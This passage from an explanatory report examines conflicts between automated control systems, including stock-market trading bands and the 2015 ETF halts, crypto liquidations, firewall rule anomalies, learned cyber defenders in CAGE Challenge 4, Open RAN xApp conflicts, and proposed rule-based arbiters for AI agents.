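The plan also leaves some cases to human judgment. If the highest bid is below the band but the lowest asking price is inside it, nobody can sell to that bidder, but trading does not pause automatically. The listing exchange may declare a pause if trading looks abnormal. Most of these *straddle states* end within five minutes, but Moise and Flaherty studied a period of less than four months and found more than 4,000 that lasted over half an hour.

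### The halts of 24 August 2015

The plan's first severe test exposed a new conflict between trading halts in funds and trading delays in the shares they held. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares or other assets, and investors trade the fund itself like a share. If a fund costs $95 while its basket is worth $100, professional traders buy the fund and sell the basket, which brings the two prices together. To do this safely, they need to know both prices and be able to trade both the fund and the basket.

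On the morning of 24 August 2015, prices dropped sharply and many shares opened late on NYSE, where the opening process was partly manual. By 9:35, five minutes after trading began, NYSE had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of an SEC staff study. Other exchanges were trading these shares, but without NYSE's opening prices, traders had trouble valuing the funds that held them. As the funds fell, the plan halted many of them, which left traders without current fund prices to help value the shares. After the 2010 crash, IDC, which represents independent directors of US funds, had warned that halts in many shares at once could cause a fund's price to diverge from the value of the shares it holds.

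SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of funds, and 220 were in other securities. The halted products averaged about three halts each, but 80% of all exchange-traded products had none. One financial adviser said his clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. He had set automatic orders to sell if prices fell 15%, but the losses had reached 30% by the time the sales went through.

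Missing share prices do not explain every price swing, because a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) found that the funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times more likely to pause than those with the smallest. A sharp fall in the number of waiting orders also made a pause more likely. The study did not test whether unopened shares in a fund affected its chance of pausing.

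The late openings also affected a separate safeguard, which stops the entire market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%. The index used prices from each share's listing exchange, so it counted unopened NYSE shares at Friday's closing price and never showed a fall of more than 5.2%. At live prices, the shares held by the largest S&P 500 fund had lost 8%. An index based on live prices would probably have halted the market, though it is unclear whether a halt would have helped.

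Reopening caused further trouble. ICI, the US fund industry's trade body, said the halts had worked but that exchanges had not coordinated their rules for restarting. Nadig (2015) reported in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump* that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows.

A halt can delay a recovery. In an invented example, a fund worth $93 falls to $70 in a panic, and trading halts. The exchange's auction rules let the price move by at most 10%, so the fund reopens at $77. The price band that morning was also 10%, so the fund can then trade no higher than $84.70. Buyers willing to pay $93 push the price to that limit almost at once, which triggers another halt under the plan. The price can't return to $93 until the second auction.

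### Changes to the bands and to reopening

An amendment that took effect in July 2016 changed the day's first reference price for shares with no opening trade. The plan had used the midpoint between the first bid and the first asking price, which could be far apart. A bid of $60 and an asking price of $110 gave a reference price of $85, so trading could pause in a share at its normal price of $100. The plan now uses the previous day's closing price. Hughes's *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* found that pauses fell by more than 75%.

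Another amendment, approved in January 2017, changed the rules for reopening. Previously, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the listing exchange had not reopened. They must now wait for the listing exchange to reopen and for new price bands, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Thirteenth Amendment* (2017). If an auction does not produce a price within its limits, the listing exchange extends the pause and widens the limits every five minutes, according to NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12*. The $93 fund would stay closed until the limits were wide enough, instead of reopening at $77 and stopping again.

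This makes every exchange depend on the listing exchange, so the amendment also sets out how trading can resume if a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening.

The plan became permanent in 2019. The exchanges used to double the bands for the first 15 minutes of the day, but according to the LULD Plan website, they now double them only in the last 25 minutes, and only for some securities.

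It is harder to show that the plan prevents bad trades. Moise and Flaherty found no overall reduction in cancelled trades under the plan compared with the simpler circuit breakers it replaced. But their data predate both amendments, and they had to count all cancelled trades, not only those cancelled because the price was clearly wrong.

The exchanges plan to extend the bands to overnight trading from 6 December 2026, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The overnight band will run from 20% below the lower of two evening prices to 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $100 and trades at $90 at 7:45 PM, the band will be $72 to $120. Trading will not pause automatically if the price reaches either end of the band, but the listing exchange may halt trading in the share for the rest of the night.

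### A rulebook that rivals must share

US securities law lets competing exchanges write a joint plan, which binds them once the SEC approves it. New exchanges have to join too, and the SEC made membership a condition of registering the Texas Stock Exchange (SEC, 2026). The plan also covers private trading venues run by brokers. Every venue must enforce written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent trades outside the bands.

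Each member has a seat on the committee that runs the plan. If all members support an amendment, they submit it to the SEC together. If at least two-thirds but not all support it, the proposal still goes to the SEC, which can take it up on its own initiative. A single exchange therefore can't block a change that the SEC wants.

This arrangement solves the problem of programs that belong to different companies by creating a shared precedence rule and an authority that can enforce it. In Spain, by contrast, the expert panel could only recommend better coordination. But the US process is slow, and the SEC approved the new reopening rules 17 months after the halts that showed they were needed.

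Brokers have separate duties under the SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010. Their systems must check each order before it reaches an exchange and block any that exceeds set credit limits or appears to be a mistake. The broker is responsible for these checks even when a customer's program generates the order. In 2012 faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million the next year, in the agency's first case under the rule.

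### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Crypto exchanges have no equivalent common plan. On 10 October 2025, crypto prices plunged after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in *liquidations* over 24 hours. In a liquidation, an exchange closes a customer's position because the collateral no longer safely covers the potential loss. Closing a bet on rising prices means selling, which can push prices down and cause further liquidations.

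If liquidations and reserves cannot cover the losses, an exchange may also close other customers' profitable positions, which is called *auto-deleveraging*. This protects the exchange but can expose a customer with balanced positions on two exchanges to losses. Suppose a trader bets on exchange A that a token's price will rise and on exchange B that it will fall, with ten tokens in each position. When the price drops from $100 to $80, the $200 loss on A matches the $200 gain on B. Exchange B then closes the profitable bet, as its rules allow. If the price falls to $60, the trader loses another $200 on A with nothing to offset it, and A may also liquidate that position under its own rules.

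Different prices for the same collateral caused further losses. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, accepted USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, as collateral and valued it at the price on its own market. That price fell to about 65 cents, while USDe stayed close to a dollar on some other venues. USDe worth $10,000 on those venues could therefore count as only $6,500 of collateral at Binance, a drop large enough to trigger a liquidation.

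Binance said it had paid about $283 million to customers who lost money because they had used USDe or two other mispriced tokens as collateral. It later announced another $400 million in support for users and firms, but did not accept liability for their losses. The first payment covered losses from Binance's own pricing, not from hedges broken by closures on other exchanges.

Binance also said that the tokens lost their normal value only after the wider market reached its low. If so, the mispricing added to customers' losses but did not start the crash. Most of what is known about the interaction comes from the exchanges and from traders. SEC staff reconstructed how the halts of August 2015 unfolded, but no public investigation appears to have traced how closures on one exchange led to losses on another in this crash.

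## Automated defenders on one computer network

Organisations protect their computer networks with software that responds to suspected attacks in seconds. It can block traffic between parts of the network, isolate a machine from all the others, revoke a user's access, or replace a machine's contents with a clean copy. A mistaken response can do as much harm as an attack. If the software isolates a payroll server by mistake, staff can't use it, just as if a hacker had shut it down.

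The stock exchanges needed a joint plan because they were rivals. A company's network defences all have one owner, who could set common rules for them, but they often come from several suppliers, and different teams configure them.

### Two firewalls in a row

A *firewall* checks each packet (a small unit of traffic) against an ordered list of rules and accepts or drops it according to the first rule that matches.

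In *Discovery of policy anomalies in distributed firewalls*, Al-Shaer and Hamed (2004) set out to identify every conflict that such rules can have. The definitions used here come from *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005). Within one firewall, an earlier rule *shadows* a later one if it matches every packet the later one matches and takes the opposite action, so the later rule never takes effect. Two rules with opposite actions are *correlated* if each matches some but not all of the other's packets. For example, one rule might accept everything from an outside accountant while another drops everything addressed to the archive server. When the accountant contacts the archive, the firewall applies whichever rule comes first.

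Firewalls can also conflict with each other. In this invented example, the accountant's traffic passes through an outer firewall run by the company's network team, then an inner one run by the finance department.

| Traffic from the accountant | Outer firewall | Inner firewall | Name of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web traffic to the payroll server | accepts | accepts | none |
| Web traffic to the archive server | accepts | drops | spuriousness |
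| File transfers to the payroll server | drops | would accept | shadowing |
| File transfers to the archive server | drops | would drop | redundancy |

In the second row, unwanted traffic crosses part of the company's network before the inner firewall drops it, which gives attackers more opportunity to flood the network. In the third row, the finance team has correctly allowed the transfers, but they still fail. The team can't find the cause in its own logs because the packets never reach its firewall.

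Al-Shaer and colleagues treat the second block in the last row as unnecessary, but a duplicate block protects against a mistake in either firewall. Suppose each team deletes its block because the other team has one, and both firewalls have a later rule that accepts everything else from the accountant. The resulting coverage gap lets the file transfers reach the archive.

### What checking the rules can prove

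Any two rules can relate in six ways, from matching exactly the same packets to having none in common. Each rule either accepts or drops packets, so a pair has four combinations of actions and 6 × 4 = 24 possible cases. Al-Shaer and colleagues checked all 24 and found that 15 cause one of the conflicts. A program that compares every pair of rules along every route can therefore find all conflicts of this kind before any traffic flows.

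The proof covers only pairs of rules. Suppose one rule drops traffic from half of an office's computers, a second drops traffic from the other half, and a third accepts traffic from the whole office. The third rule never takes effect, although neither of the first two shadows it alone. A check of pairs would report only that the third rule is broader than the first two, and administrators often write rules that way on purpose.

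Such a check also cannot determine which firewall is right, because that depends on why each team wrote its rule, just as the earlier case depended on why the parent blocked a phone number.

Defenders that learn have no list of rules to check. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) examines one called KEEP, which chooses its actions using 476,167 numbers learned in training and a random draw, so it may respond differently when the same situation recurs. Researchers therefore have to run such a defender many times and measure what happens.

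### Five defenders in a simulated network

They often do this in a simulation called CAGE Challenge 4, released in February 2024 by TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The organisers, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, designed it to test multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error to earn a higher score (*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*).

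According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the simulated network belongs to a military base. Two field networks each have a restricted zone and an operational zone, with one defender per zone. A fifth defender covers the headquarters. No defender covers the contractor network, where the attacker starts.

A defender can inspect a machine, set up a decoy service, remove malicious programs, restore the machine, or block and allow traffic between zones. Restoring takes five time steps, during which the defender can't cancel it or do anything else. Each defender observes only its own part of the network and 8-bit messages from the other defenders. Eight bits are just enough to identify one of up to 16 machines in a zone and one of 16 possible conditions for that machine.

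Simulated users work on every machine, and the team loses points when they cannot, whether the attacker, a blocked connection or a restore stopped them. The team normally loses one point for a failed task on a machine in an operational zone, but it loses ten while that zone's mission is active.

The users also set off false alerts with about 1% of their actions. In a zone of 16 machines, that could mean 80 false alerts over a 500-step run. A defender that restored a machine after each false alert would spend 400 steps on restores.

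### The scores and the winning strategies

A team starts at zero and can only lose points. Its score is the average over 100 runs.

| Defenders | How they choose actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge winner | hand-written rules | −113.81 |
| H-MARL Expert (published after the challenge) | learned | −129.53 |
| KEEP (fifth of 14 entries) | learned | −193.68 |
| Language-model defenders | OpenAI's o1-mini | about −2,888 |
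| No defence | | −6,592.68 |

KEEP was the best entry that did not rely on hand-written rules, according to its developers' paper, *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025). Each of its five agents learned separately how to defend its own part of the network.

Small differences between scores may be due to chance. Rice and colleagues estimate that KEEP's average over 100 runs has a standard error of about six points. If the top entries' averages vary as much, the winner's lead of less than five points over the runner-up is weak evidence that it is the better entry.

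In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) credits the hand-written entries with choosing valid actions, filtering alerts, adjusting traffic to the phase of the mission and restoring machines selectively. The simulator reports a suspicious event only once, but the winning program kept the affected machine flagged until the program had cleaned or restored it.

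The language-model score comes from *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025). It is only roughly comparable with the others, because the study used its own communication protocol and compared defenders over just two runs. The model was also a small one from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

All these scores measure how well a team defends, but they can't show whether its members interfered with each other. The headquarters defender might block traffic from a zone just as that zone's own defender finishes cleaning it, and so stop only legitimate users. The team would lose points, as it would if a single defender had blocked the wrong zone. To distinguish these cases, researchers could record which defender's action stopped each user, or replace one defender at a time.

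### Too many restores

Silva set a limit of 50 restores per run, a form of rate limit on enforcement. Defenders trained only to raise their score exceeded it in every run, averaging between 311 and 430 restores. Each restore takes five steps, so five defenders can complete at most 500 restores in 500 steps. These defenders therefore spent most of their time on restores, unless the count includes orders that the simulator ignored.

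Silva's defenders averaged more than 60 restores each, so a simpler explanation than indirect conflict is that each one restored too much. In an indirect conflict, five defenders could break the team's limit with 11 restores each, even if each number looked reasonable on its own.

Adding a penalty for restores during training, along with a check on actions that would exceed the limits, cut one design's average from 355 to about 16. The team then broke the limit in 0.3% of runs. Defenders that never restored anything would also stay within the limit, so compliance is useful only if the team also maintains its security score.

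KEEP had a different weakness. Rice and colleagues compared its restores with the true state of the network and found that more than half were on machines that the attacker did not control just before the restore finished. This would be poor defence even with a single defender. In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad describe how an attacker can also plant misleading signals to provoke automated defences into harming the network they protect.

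### Orders to a busy defender

The clearest evidence of conflict in this simulation comes from an experiment in which Rice and colleagues wrote a supervisor program. The supervisor always knew which machines the attacker controlled and ordered the defenders to restore them. It waited at least 32 steps between orders to the same defender.

Many orders had no effect because the defender was still busy with an earlier action. The simulator in effect gives precedence to the action already in progress. TTCP's instructions tell defenders to wait, but the simulator discards an early order without reporting an error. In tests against an aggressive attacker, about 40% of the supervisor's orders to KEEP and 64% of those to H-MARL never took effect. The supervisor then sent nothing for 32 steps, as if the orders had taken effect.

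In a second version, the supervisor gave orders only to idle defenders, and about 99% of those orders took effect. The table shows how each version changed the score relative to the same defenders without a supervisor.

| Defenders and attacker | Orders sent at any time | Orders sent only to idle defenders |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP, standard attacker | −12.8 | +12.5 |
| H-MARL, standard attacker | −24.3 | +3.3 |
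| KEEP, aggressive attacker | +452.3 | +624.9 |
| H-MARL, aggressive attacker | +98.5 | +414.8 |

The simulator deducts a point for every restore order, even one it discards, though TTCP's penalty tables do not mention this. The deduction makes a supervisor with perfect information appear to have worsened H-MARL's performance against the standard attacker. Without it, the supervisor improved both teams' scores. In a more extreme test, a supervisor that sent about 400 orders per run scored 327 points lower than one that waited for idle defenders. The defenders carried out exactly the same actions in both cases, so the network was no worse off.

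Against the aggressive attacker, waiting for idle defenders gained 173 points with KEEP and 316 with H-MARL. The deduction explains only 12 and 21 of those points, so most of the harm was real. It came from restores that never happened because the orders were discarded, and from the supervisor's silence after those orders. This shows a conflict between a supervisor and the defenders under it, but not between the defenders.

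The language-model defenders made a similar mistake. In about a fifth of the 499 recorded decisions from one run, the model identified that a decoy was still being set up but ordered an inspection anyway. The simulator discards such orders too. Rice and colleagues recommend that it return an error and show defenders when they are busy, which would let a supervisor try again at once.

### Who decides to isolate a machine

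On a real network, a single response may involve three organisations. Expel, which monitors customers' networks for attacks, describes such an arrangement in its setup guide for software from another security company, Cybereason. When Expel's security team identifies a machine that needs isolating, Expel's software sends the command to Cybereason's, then keeps checking until the machine is isolated.

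The customer decides in advance which machines Expel may isolate, by giving it either an allow list of permitted machines or a deny list of excluded ones. Customers can also allow some actions on a machine and forbid others. Expel's example is a critical server that nobody may take offline, but on which Expel may stop a suspicious program.

The type of list matters when someone forgets to update it. Suppose a shop adds a new server for online orders and nobody updates the list. With a deny list, Expel could isolate the server after a false alarm and stop the shop's online sales. With an allow list, Expel could not isolate it automatically, even if an attacker were using it to reach other machines.

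If a false alarm stopped sales, the shop would have failed to update its list, Expel would have misjudged the alert, and Cybereason's software would have worked correctly. Thompson's test would count against both the shop and Expel, because either could have foreseen that a list of servers would go out of date. The contract could prevent much of the dispute by stating who updates the list, how soon after a change they must do so, and who can release an isolated machine at night.

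Expel's settings divide up the decisions, but who pays for a mistake depends on the contract. A supplier may limit its liability there, as AWS does. Hiring a supplier also does not always transfer the customer's own duties, as the rules for British banks show.

The owner also has to coordinate suppliers that have no contract with each other. While Expel isolates the order server, another company's software might revoke the account of the only administrator who can reconnect it, because of a login at an unusual hour. Each supplier could defend its own decision. Only the shop has a contract with both, so it would have to arrange an exception or a second administrator beforehand.

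## Competing control programs in mobile phone networks

Mobile operators are starting to face the same problem as the shop, because they can now buy control programs from suppliers that have no contract with each other. These programs can change a network's settings several times a second, which is too fast for a person to settle each conflict between them.

Traditionally, one company supplied a base station and its control software. *Open RAN* lets operators mix suppliers within the radio access network (RAN), the equipment that connects phones to the rest of the network. The O-RAN Alliance, a consortium of operators, suppliers and academics, writes the specifications. Programs called *xApps* run on a shared controller and react within 10 milliseconds to one second, while *rApps* work more slowly. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* cites an industry count of more than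 50 companies developing such programs.

An xApp that shuts down a cell to limit power use is an enforcement system. Other xApps only adjust settings, but they can conflict in the same ways.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

In Open RAN, a direct conflict occurs when two programs assign different values to the same setting. For example, one setting determines how readily a phone switches to a neighbouring cell. A load balancer changes it to move users out of a crowded cell, and a program that prevents dropped calls changes it back. The latest command takes effect, and the other program receives no notice. When that program detects no improvement, it sends its command again, so the two can keep overriding each other indefinitely.

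In both indirect and implicit conflicts, different settings affect the same performance, as the power plants in Spain did through voltage. Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, call such a conflict indirect if the connection is observable and implicit if it is not. An implicit conflict could therefore become indirect once an engineer discovers the connection, without any change to the network. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) criticises the Alliance's definitions as unclear on this point, and treats a conflict between an energy saver and a load balancer as implicit.

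An invented example shows how that conflict can arise. Neighbouring cells A and B can each carry 100 units of traffic. On odd-numbered steps, the load balancer moves ten units out of any cell carrying more than 80. On even-numbered steps, the energy saver shuts down any cell carrying less than 30, or restarts a cell that was shut down if its neighbour is overloaded.

| Step | What happens | Traffic in A | Traffic in B |
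|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting position | 90 | 15 |
| 1 | The load balancer moves ten units to B | 80 | 25 |
| 2 | The energy saver shuts B, and its users move to A | 105 | off |
| 3 | The load balancer has nowhere to move traffic | 105 | off |
| 4 | The energy saver restarts B | 105 | 0 |
| 5 | The load balancer moves ten units to B | 95 | 10 |
| 6 | The energy saver shuts B again | 105 | off |

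The pattern then repeats, with A overloaded for three steps in every four, although the two cells together could carry nearly twice the traffic. The energy saver could avoid this by shutting down B only when the combined traffic is below 80, but its supplier would have to know that A's traffic matters and have access to that figure.

### How operators can find conflicts

The simplest check compares the settings each program controls. In PACIFISTA, a framework for testing Open RAN programs, each supplier lists these settings in a manifest, and any setting on two lists is a possible direct conflict. This check would miss the two-cell example, where one program changes how phones switch cells and the other turns a cell off.

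Conflict detection can flag harmless combinations of programs. If one program accepts any transmission power from 20 to 30 watts and another accepts 25 to 40, both can work with a setting between 25 and 30. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* reports that Zolghadr and colleagues confirmed this principle in simulations in 2026, but only for programs that act when performance leaves a fixed range.

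Finding an indirect conflict requires a map from settings to performance measures. The system in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) records which program controls each setting, which measures the setting affects and which program is responsible for each measure. It also logs recent changes and missed performance targets. If A became overloaded, the system could check recent changes and find that the energy saver had shut B down. It would classify the conflict as indirect if the map already connected B's power to A's traffic, and as implicit if not.

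Someone has to build that map, and suppliers may not reveal how their programs work. Machine learning can estimate some of the connections, but the survey found no method that discovers all of them automatically.

Timing alone does not prove the cause either, because A might have become overloaded when a football match ended. The survey describes a 2026 method by Riggio that ranks the possible causes of a performance change after several rApps have acted. When the evidence cannot separate the causes, the method reports shared responsibility, which avoids unsupported blame but would leave an operator not knowing which supplier should pay.

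Operators can also look for conflicts before deployment. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) notes that O-RAN specifications already require offline training and validation, but that conflicts can still arise as conditions change. Suppliers could train their programs together, but they would have to cooperate, and the need for cooperation was also an obstacle to resolving conflicts between telephone features.

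### What PACIFISTA measured

PACIFISTA runs each program in a test network, records how it behaves, and compares two programs' records to estimate how severely they would conflict. Brach del Prever and colleagues tested eight of these programs, called xApps, on an emulated network with one base station and six users. Five divided the available radio capacity at random around fixed averages, choosing a new split every quarter of a second. The other three had learned their strategies by trial and error.

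Broadband users' data speed was 16.4% lower when program 1 ran with program 2, which behaved similarly, than when program 1 ran alone. It was 31.8% lower when program 1 ran with program 5, which behaved very differently. The paper's introduction gives a loss of about 50% for what the paper later identifies as the same two programs, without explaining the difference.

Broadband users were bound to lose some capacity because programs 2 and 5 aimed to give them less than program 1 did, so these losses do not measure wasted capacity. Other users could gain from the same conflict. Adding program 2 gave users who needed quick responses 51% more capacity and cut their queue of waiting data by 84%. Capacity swung more widely as the programs' targets moved further apart, which is a clearer sign of harm than the losses.

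PACIFISTA scores the severity of each conflict from 0 to 1, and the operator sets the highest score it will accept. The framework goes through the programs in order of priority and leaves out any that score above that limit with a program already chosen. Program 1's scores with programs 2 to 5 were 0.21, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.59. If program 1 has top priority, a limit of 0.25 admits only program 2 alongside it, while a limit of 0.5 excludes only program 5. The operator's ranking also affects which programs run, because giving program 5 top priority at the 0.5 limit excludes programs 1 and 2 instead.

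A program that acts more often also has more control over the result. If one program sets a cell's power every tenth of a second and another does so once a second, the slower program's setting lasts at most a tenth of each second. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) therefore gives more weight to programs that act more often, and reports that a prototype accurately predicted how conflicts affected performance.

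### Ways to settle a conflict

The simplest method is a precedence rule. The survey describes a 2025 experiment in which Sultana and colleagues routed every command through a checkpoint that blocked the lower-priority program. Data speeds improved across 20 runs on real radio equipment, but the researchers did not report how much delay the checkpoint added.

A fixed priority can make one program miss its target even when a compromise would satisfy both. Suppose a coverage program requests 40 watts but meets its target at 26 or more, while an energy saver requests 20 but meets its target at 28 or less. At 40 watts the energy saver misses its target, and at 20 the coverage program does, but any value from 26 to 28 satisfies both.

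*QACM* (2024), short for quality-of-service-aware conflict mitigation, uses predictions of each program's performance to find a setting that lets as many programs as possible meet their targets. If the coverage program needed at least 30 watts, no setting would satisfy both programs, and the result would depend on the weight given to each target.

*xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024) reports that QACM did well at meeting service targets compared with benchmark methods in initial tests. But Brach del Prever and colleagues point out that QACM relies heavily on predicting performance, which is hard in a real network, and that it was tested in a simplified simulation.

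Weighted methods can produce modest gains. The survey cites research by Banerjee and colleagues in which adding weights improved results by up to 7.7% in an artificial example with two programs, but by only 2% in a simulation of a network in Hamburg.

Suppliers can also manipulate such methods if the methods rely on their reports. The coverage program's supplier could claim that the program needs 35 watts when it needs only 26. No value would then appear to satisfy both programs, and a high weight for coverage would raise the power to 35 watts. In a simulation of five cells, Banerjee and colleagues found that false reports could reduce overall performance by 10%. The survey found no study of mobile networks that used a method designed to make honest reporting the best strategy.

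An arbiter can also delay or reject commands. ACCoRD, a 2026 system by Adamczyk and Kliks, can leave a decision unchanged, adjust it gradually, or reject it and impose a waiting period. In a simulation of eight base stations at medium and high traffic, it had the lowest penalty score of the methods compared. A delay alone would not solve the two-cell example, because B would settle at 25 units, still below the shutdown limit, and the energy saver would shut it down as soon as the delay ended.

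Rollback restores an earlier setting after performance has fallen. It requires a record of that setting, and it cannot undo every effect of the change. For example, restarting B would not reconnect calls that dropped while it was off.

A *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the network, can test commands before they take effect. According to the survey, *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes a system that tries 21 weighted combinations of two requested values on a twin. If the requests were 20 and 40 watts and the weights were evenly spaced, it would test every whole number of watts from 20 to 40. When the twin's recent predictions have been too inaccurate, the system uses the best action it has already evaluated.

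These methods are hard to compare because researchers have no shared benchmark. Of the 71 Open RAN papers in the survey, 41 relied on simulations and 19 used controllers or test networks. None showed a system detecting an implicit conflict on a physical controller, finding its cause, fixing it and confirming that performance had recovered.

### Withdrawing a decision when its assumptions fail

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, a September 2026 review by Belter and Głabowski, addresses stale authorisation, the problem behind the Amazon outage. It proposes recording each decision's assumptions and dependencies alongside it, then rechecking them before and after the action takes effect.

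For example, the decision to shut down B might depend on traffic staying low, A having enough spare capacity and no other program needing B. If another program then forecasts a surge, the decision is no longer valid. A separate checking system could replace the shutdown with a reduction in power, which would save some energy and keep B available.

A program that learns may not be able to state its assumptions. The paper suggests inferring them from a combination of the operator's rules, a snapshot of conditions when the program made the decision, tools that estimate which inputs mattered, and the program's past results. If these leave gaps, the checking system can treat the decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. This is cautious, but it could cancel many sound decisions on a busy network.

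When decisions conflict, the checking system can accept, modify, delay, reject or roll back an action. Three criteria determine which program has priority, and two more help determine how strongly to intervene.

| Criterion | What it considers | If the energy saver tries to shut B |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Whether service depends on the action | Relieving A protects service; shutting B only saves power |
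| Precedence | Whether the operator has set a rule | The operator might put capacity before energy at busy times |
| Urgency | Which action loses its value sooner | Relief for A is useful only while A is crowded |
| Reversibility | How easily the system can undo the action | B can restart, so a change or a delay may be enough |
| Severity | How much harm the conflict could do | An overload in A would justify rejection or rollback |

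All three priority criteria favour the load balancer here, but they could conflict in other cases. For example, a minor action might be urgent while a critical one could wait. The paper gives no formula for combining the criteria, and it leaves open what to do when two programs are equally critical or their goals are not comparable.

The proposal draws on the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that takes over when the system detects unsafe behaviour. Designers can then use an advanced controller that is too complex to verify, as long as the simple one is reliable and takes over in time. Keeping Volvo's emergency braking as a last resort behind Uber's software would have followed the same principle.

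A mobile network is harder to protect this way because no single fallback is safe for every purpose. Running every cell at full power would protect coverage but could increase interference between neighbouring cells. Researchers have extended Simplex to groups of controllers, each with its own safety mechanism, but Belter and Głabowski want a system that also handles programs with different goals and speeds.

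The checks must also be fast. If a program has 100 milliseconds to respond and needs 60 to decide and 25 to apply its decision, only 15 remain for checking. If the checks don't finish in time, the proposed default is to reject the lower-priority action and let the other proceed. That settles the conflict, but the higher-priority action could still be harmful.

The paper presents only an initial design and formal model, without tests. It states that experiments must establish how quickly the design works and how many programs it can handle.

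### Who has to resolve the conflict

O-RAN specifications give the shared controller a role in managing conflicts but do not determine which program should take priority. According to the survey, a European standard from October 2026 describes how the controller can request help from xApps in detecting, avoiding or resolving a conflict. The standard defines the roles and messages but lets implementers choose the type of help. The specifications also have no procedure for conflicts between programs on different controllers, so operators must rely on general management connections or separate agreements.

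Slides from O-RAN SC, the community that develops open-source software for these networks, describe a conflict manager that xApps can consult before acting. It handles only direct conflicts, and an xApp that did not consult it would receive no guidance. By contrast, the checkpoint that Sultana and colleagues tested intercepted every command.

Better records would help an operator hold suppliers to account. ORACLE, a 2026 prototype described in the survey, records each proposed change, its predicted effect, the decision and the actual result in a shared ledger. This links each decision to its outcome, which neither log could do in the payroll example. ORACLE averaged 15.4 seconds per decision, which is acceptable for slow rApps but far too long for xApps.

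Like the shop, the operator has a contract with each supplier and could use it to assign responsibility in advance. The contract could require suppliers to declare which settings their programs change and which performance measures they are known to affect. A supplier that concealed a known effect would answer for the resulting conflict. The operator would answer if the supplier had declared the effect and the operator had set no priority.

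## Proposed arbiters for AI agents, and tests of fault-finding

A contract can require a supplier to declare which settings its program changes, but the supplier of an AI agent often can't know. The agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as commands for restarting servers or editing files. Given a goal, it chooses an action, examines the result and chooses again until it finishes or gives up.

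*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) contrasts this with controllers in Kubernetes, software that keeps programs running across many machines. Those controllers compare a system's actual state with the desired one and apply corrections that a developer wrote beforehand, so an engineer can read two controllers and look for corrections that conflict. An agent works out its corrections only after it encounters the problem. Its tools and permissions limit what it can do, but an agent with 30 commands can still choose among 27,000 (30 × 30 × 30) sequences of three, before counting the machines it could run them on.

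In 2026 researchers proposed several arbiters for agents that share a system. An invented conflict shows how four of the designs differ. At 2:00 AM a recovery agent starts restoring a shop's order server from a backup, which takes 40 minutes and needs a network link to the backup store. At 2:10 a security agent detects a stolen password in use on the server and asks to cut the server off from the network. Doing so would leave the database half restored and the shop offline, but waiting would give the thief another half hour, perhaps enough to reach the backups. An experienced engineer might instead block everything except the link to the backup store.

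### Deciding by rule

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) requires the organisation to settle such conflicts before the agents start work. Each constraint on an agent includes its source, what it forbids, when the software checks it and what happens if an action breaks it. A gate allows an action only if no agent's hard constraint forbids it. If the constraints rule out every available action, the question goes to a person.

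If the shop has a hard constraint against disconnecting a server during a restore, the gate blocks the isolation at once. If a second constraint forbids restoring a server while an intruder is using it, the gate also blocks the recovery agent's next step, and the operator on duty has to decide. If nobody answers in time, SARC blocks the action. That default suits Besanson's main example, a purchase above €50,000, because blocking it only delays an order. It suits enforcement responses less well, because blocking the isolation leaves the intruder connected. The shop would need to set a different default for security actions in advance.

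The operator may also be slow to respond. Besanson models the delay with a standard queueing formula. If two operators take an average of six minutes per case, a new case waits about 1.3 minutes when they are busy 42% of the time and about 26 minutes when they are busy 90% of the time. A serious attack could trigger many requests at once, so waits would be longest when a quick decision was most needed.

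Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing agent, with 1,000 orders in each of 50 runs. Checking orders only afterwards let through an average of 26.8 forbidden purchases per run. SARC and two simpler methods, all of which checked orders beforehand, let through none. When the checks missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, SARC let through 3.66 per run. The simulation did not include conflicts between agents, so SARC's rules for those conflicts have been designed but not tested.

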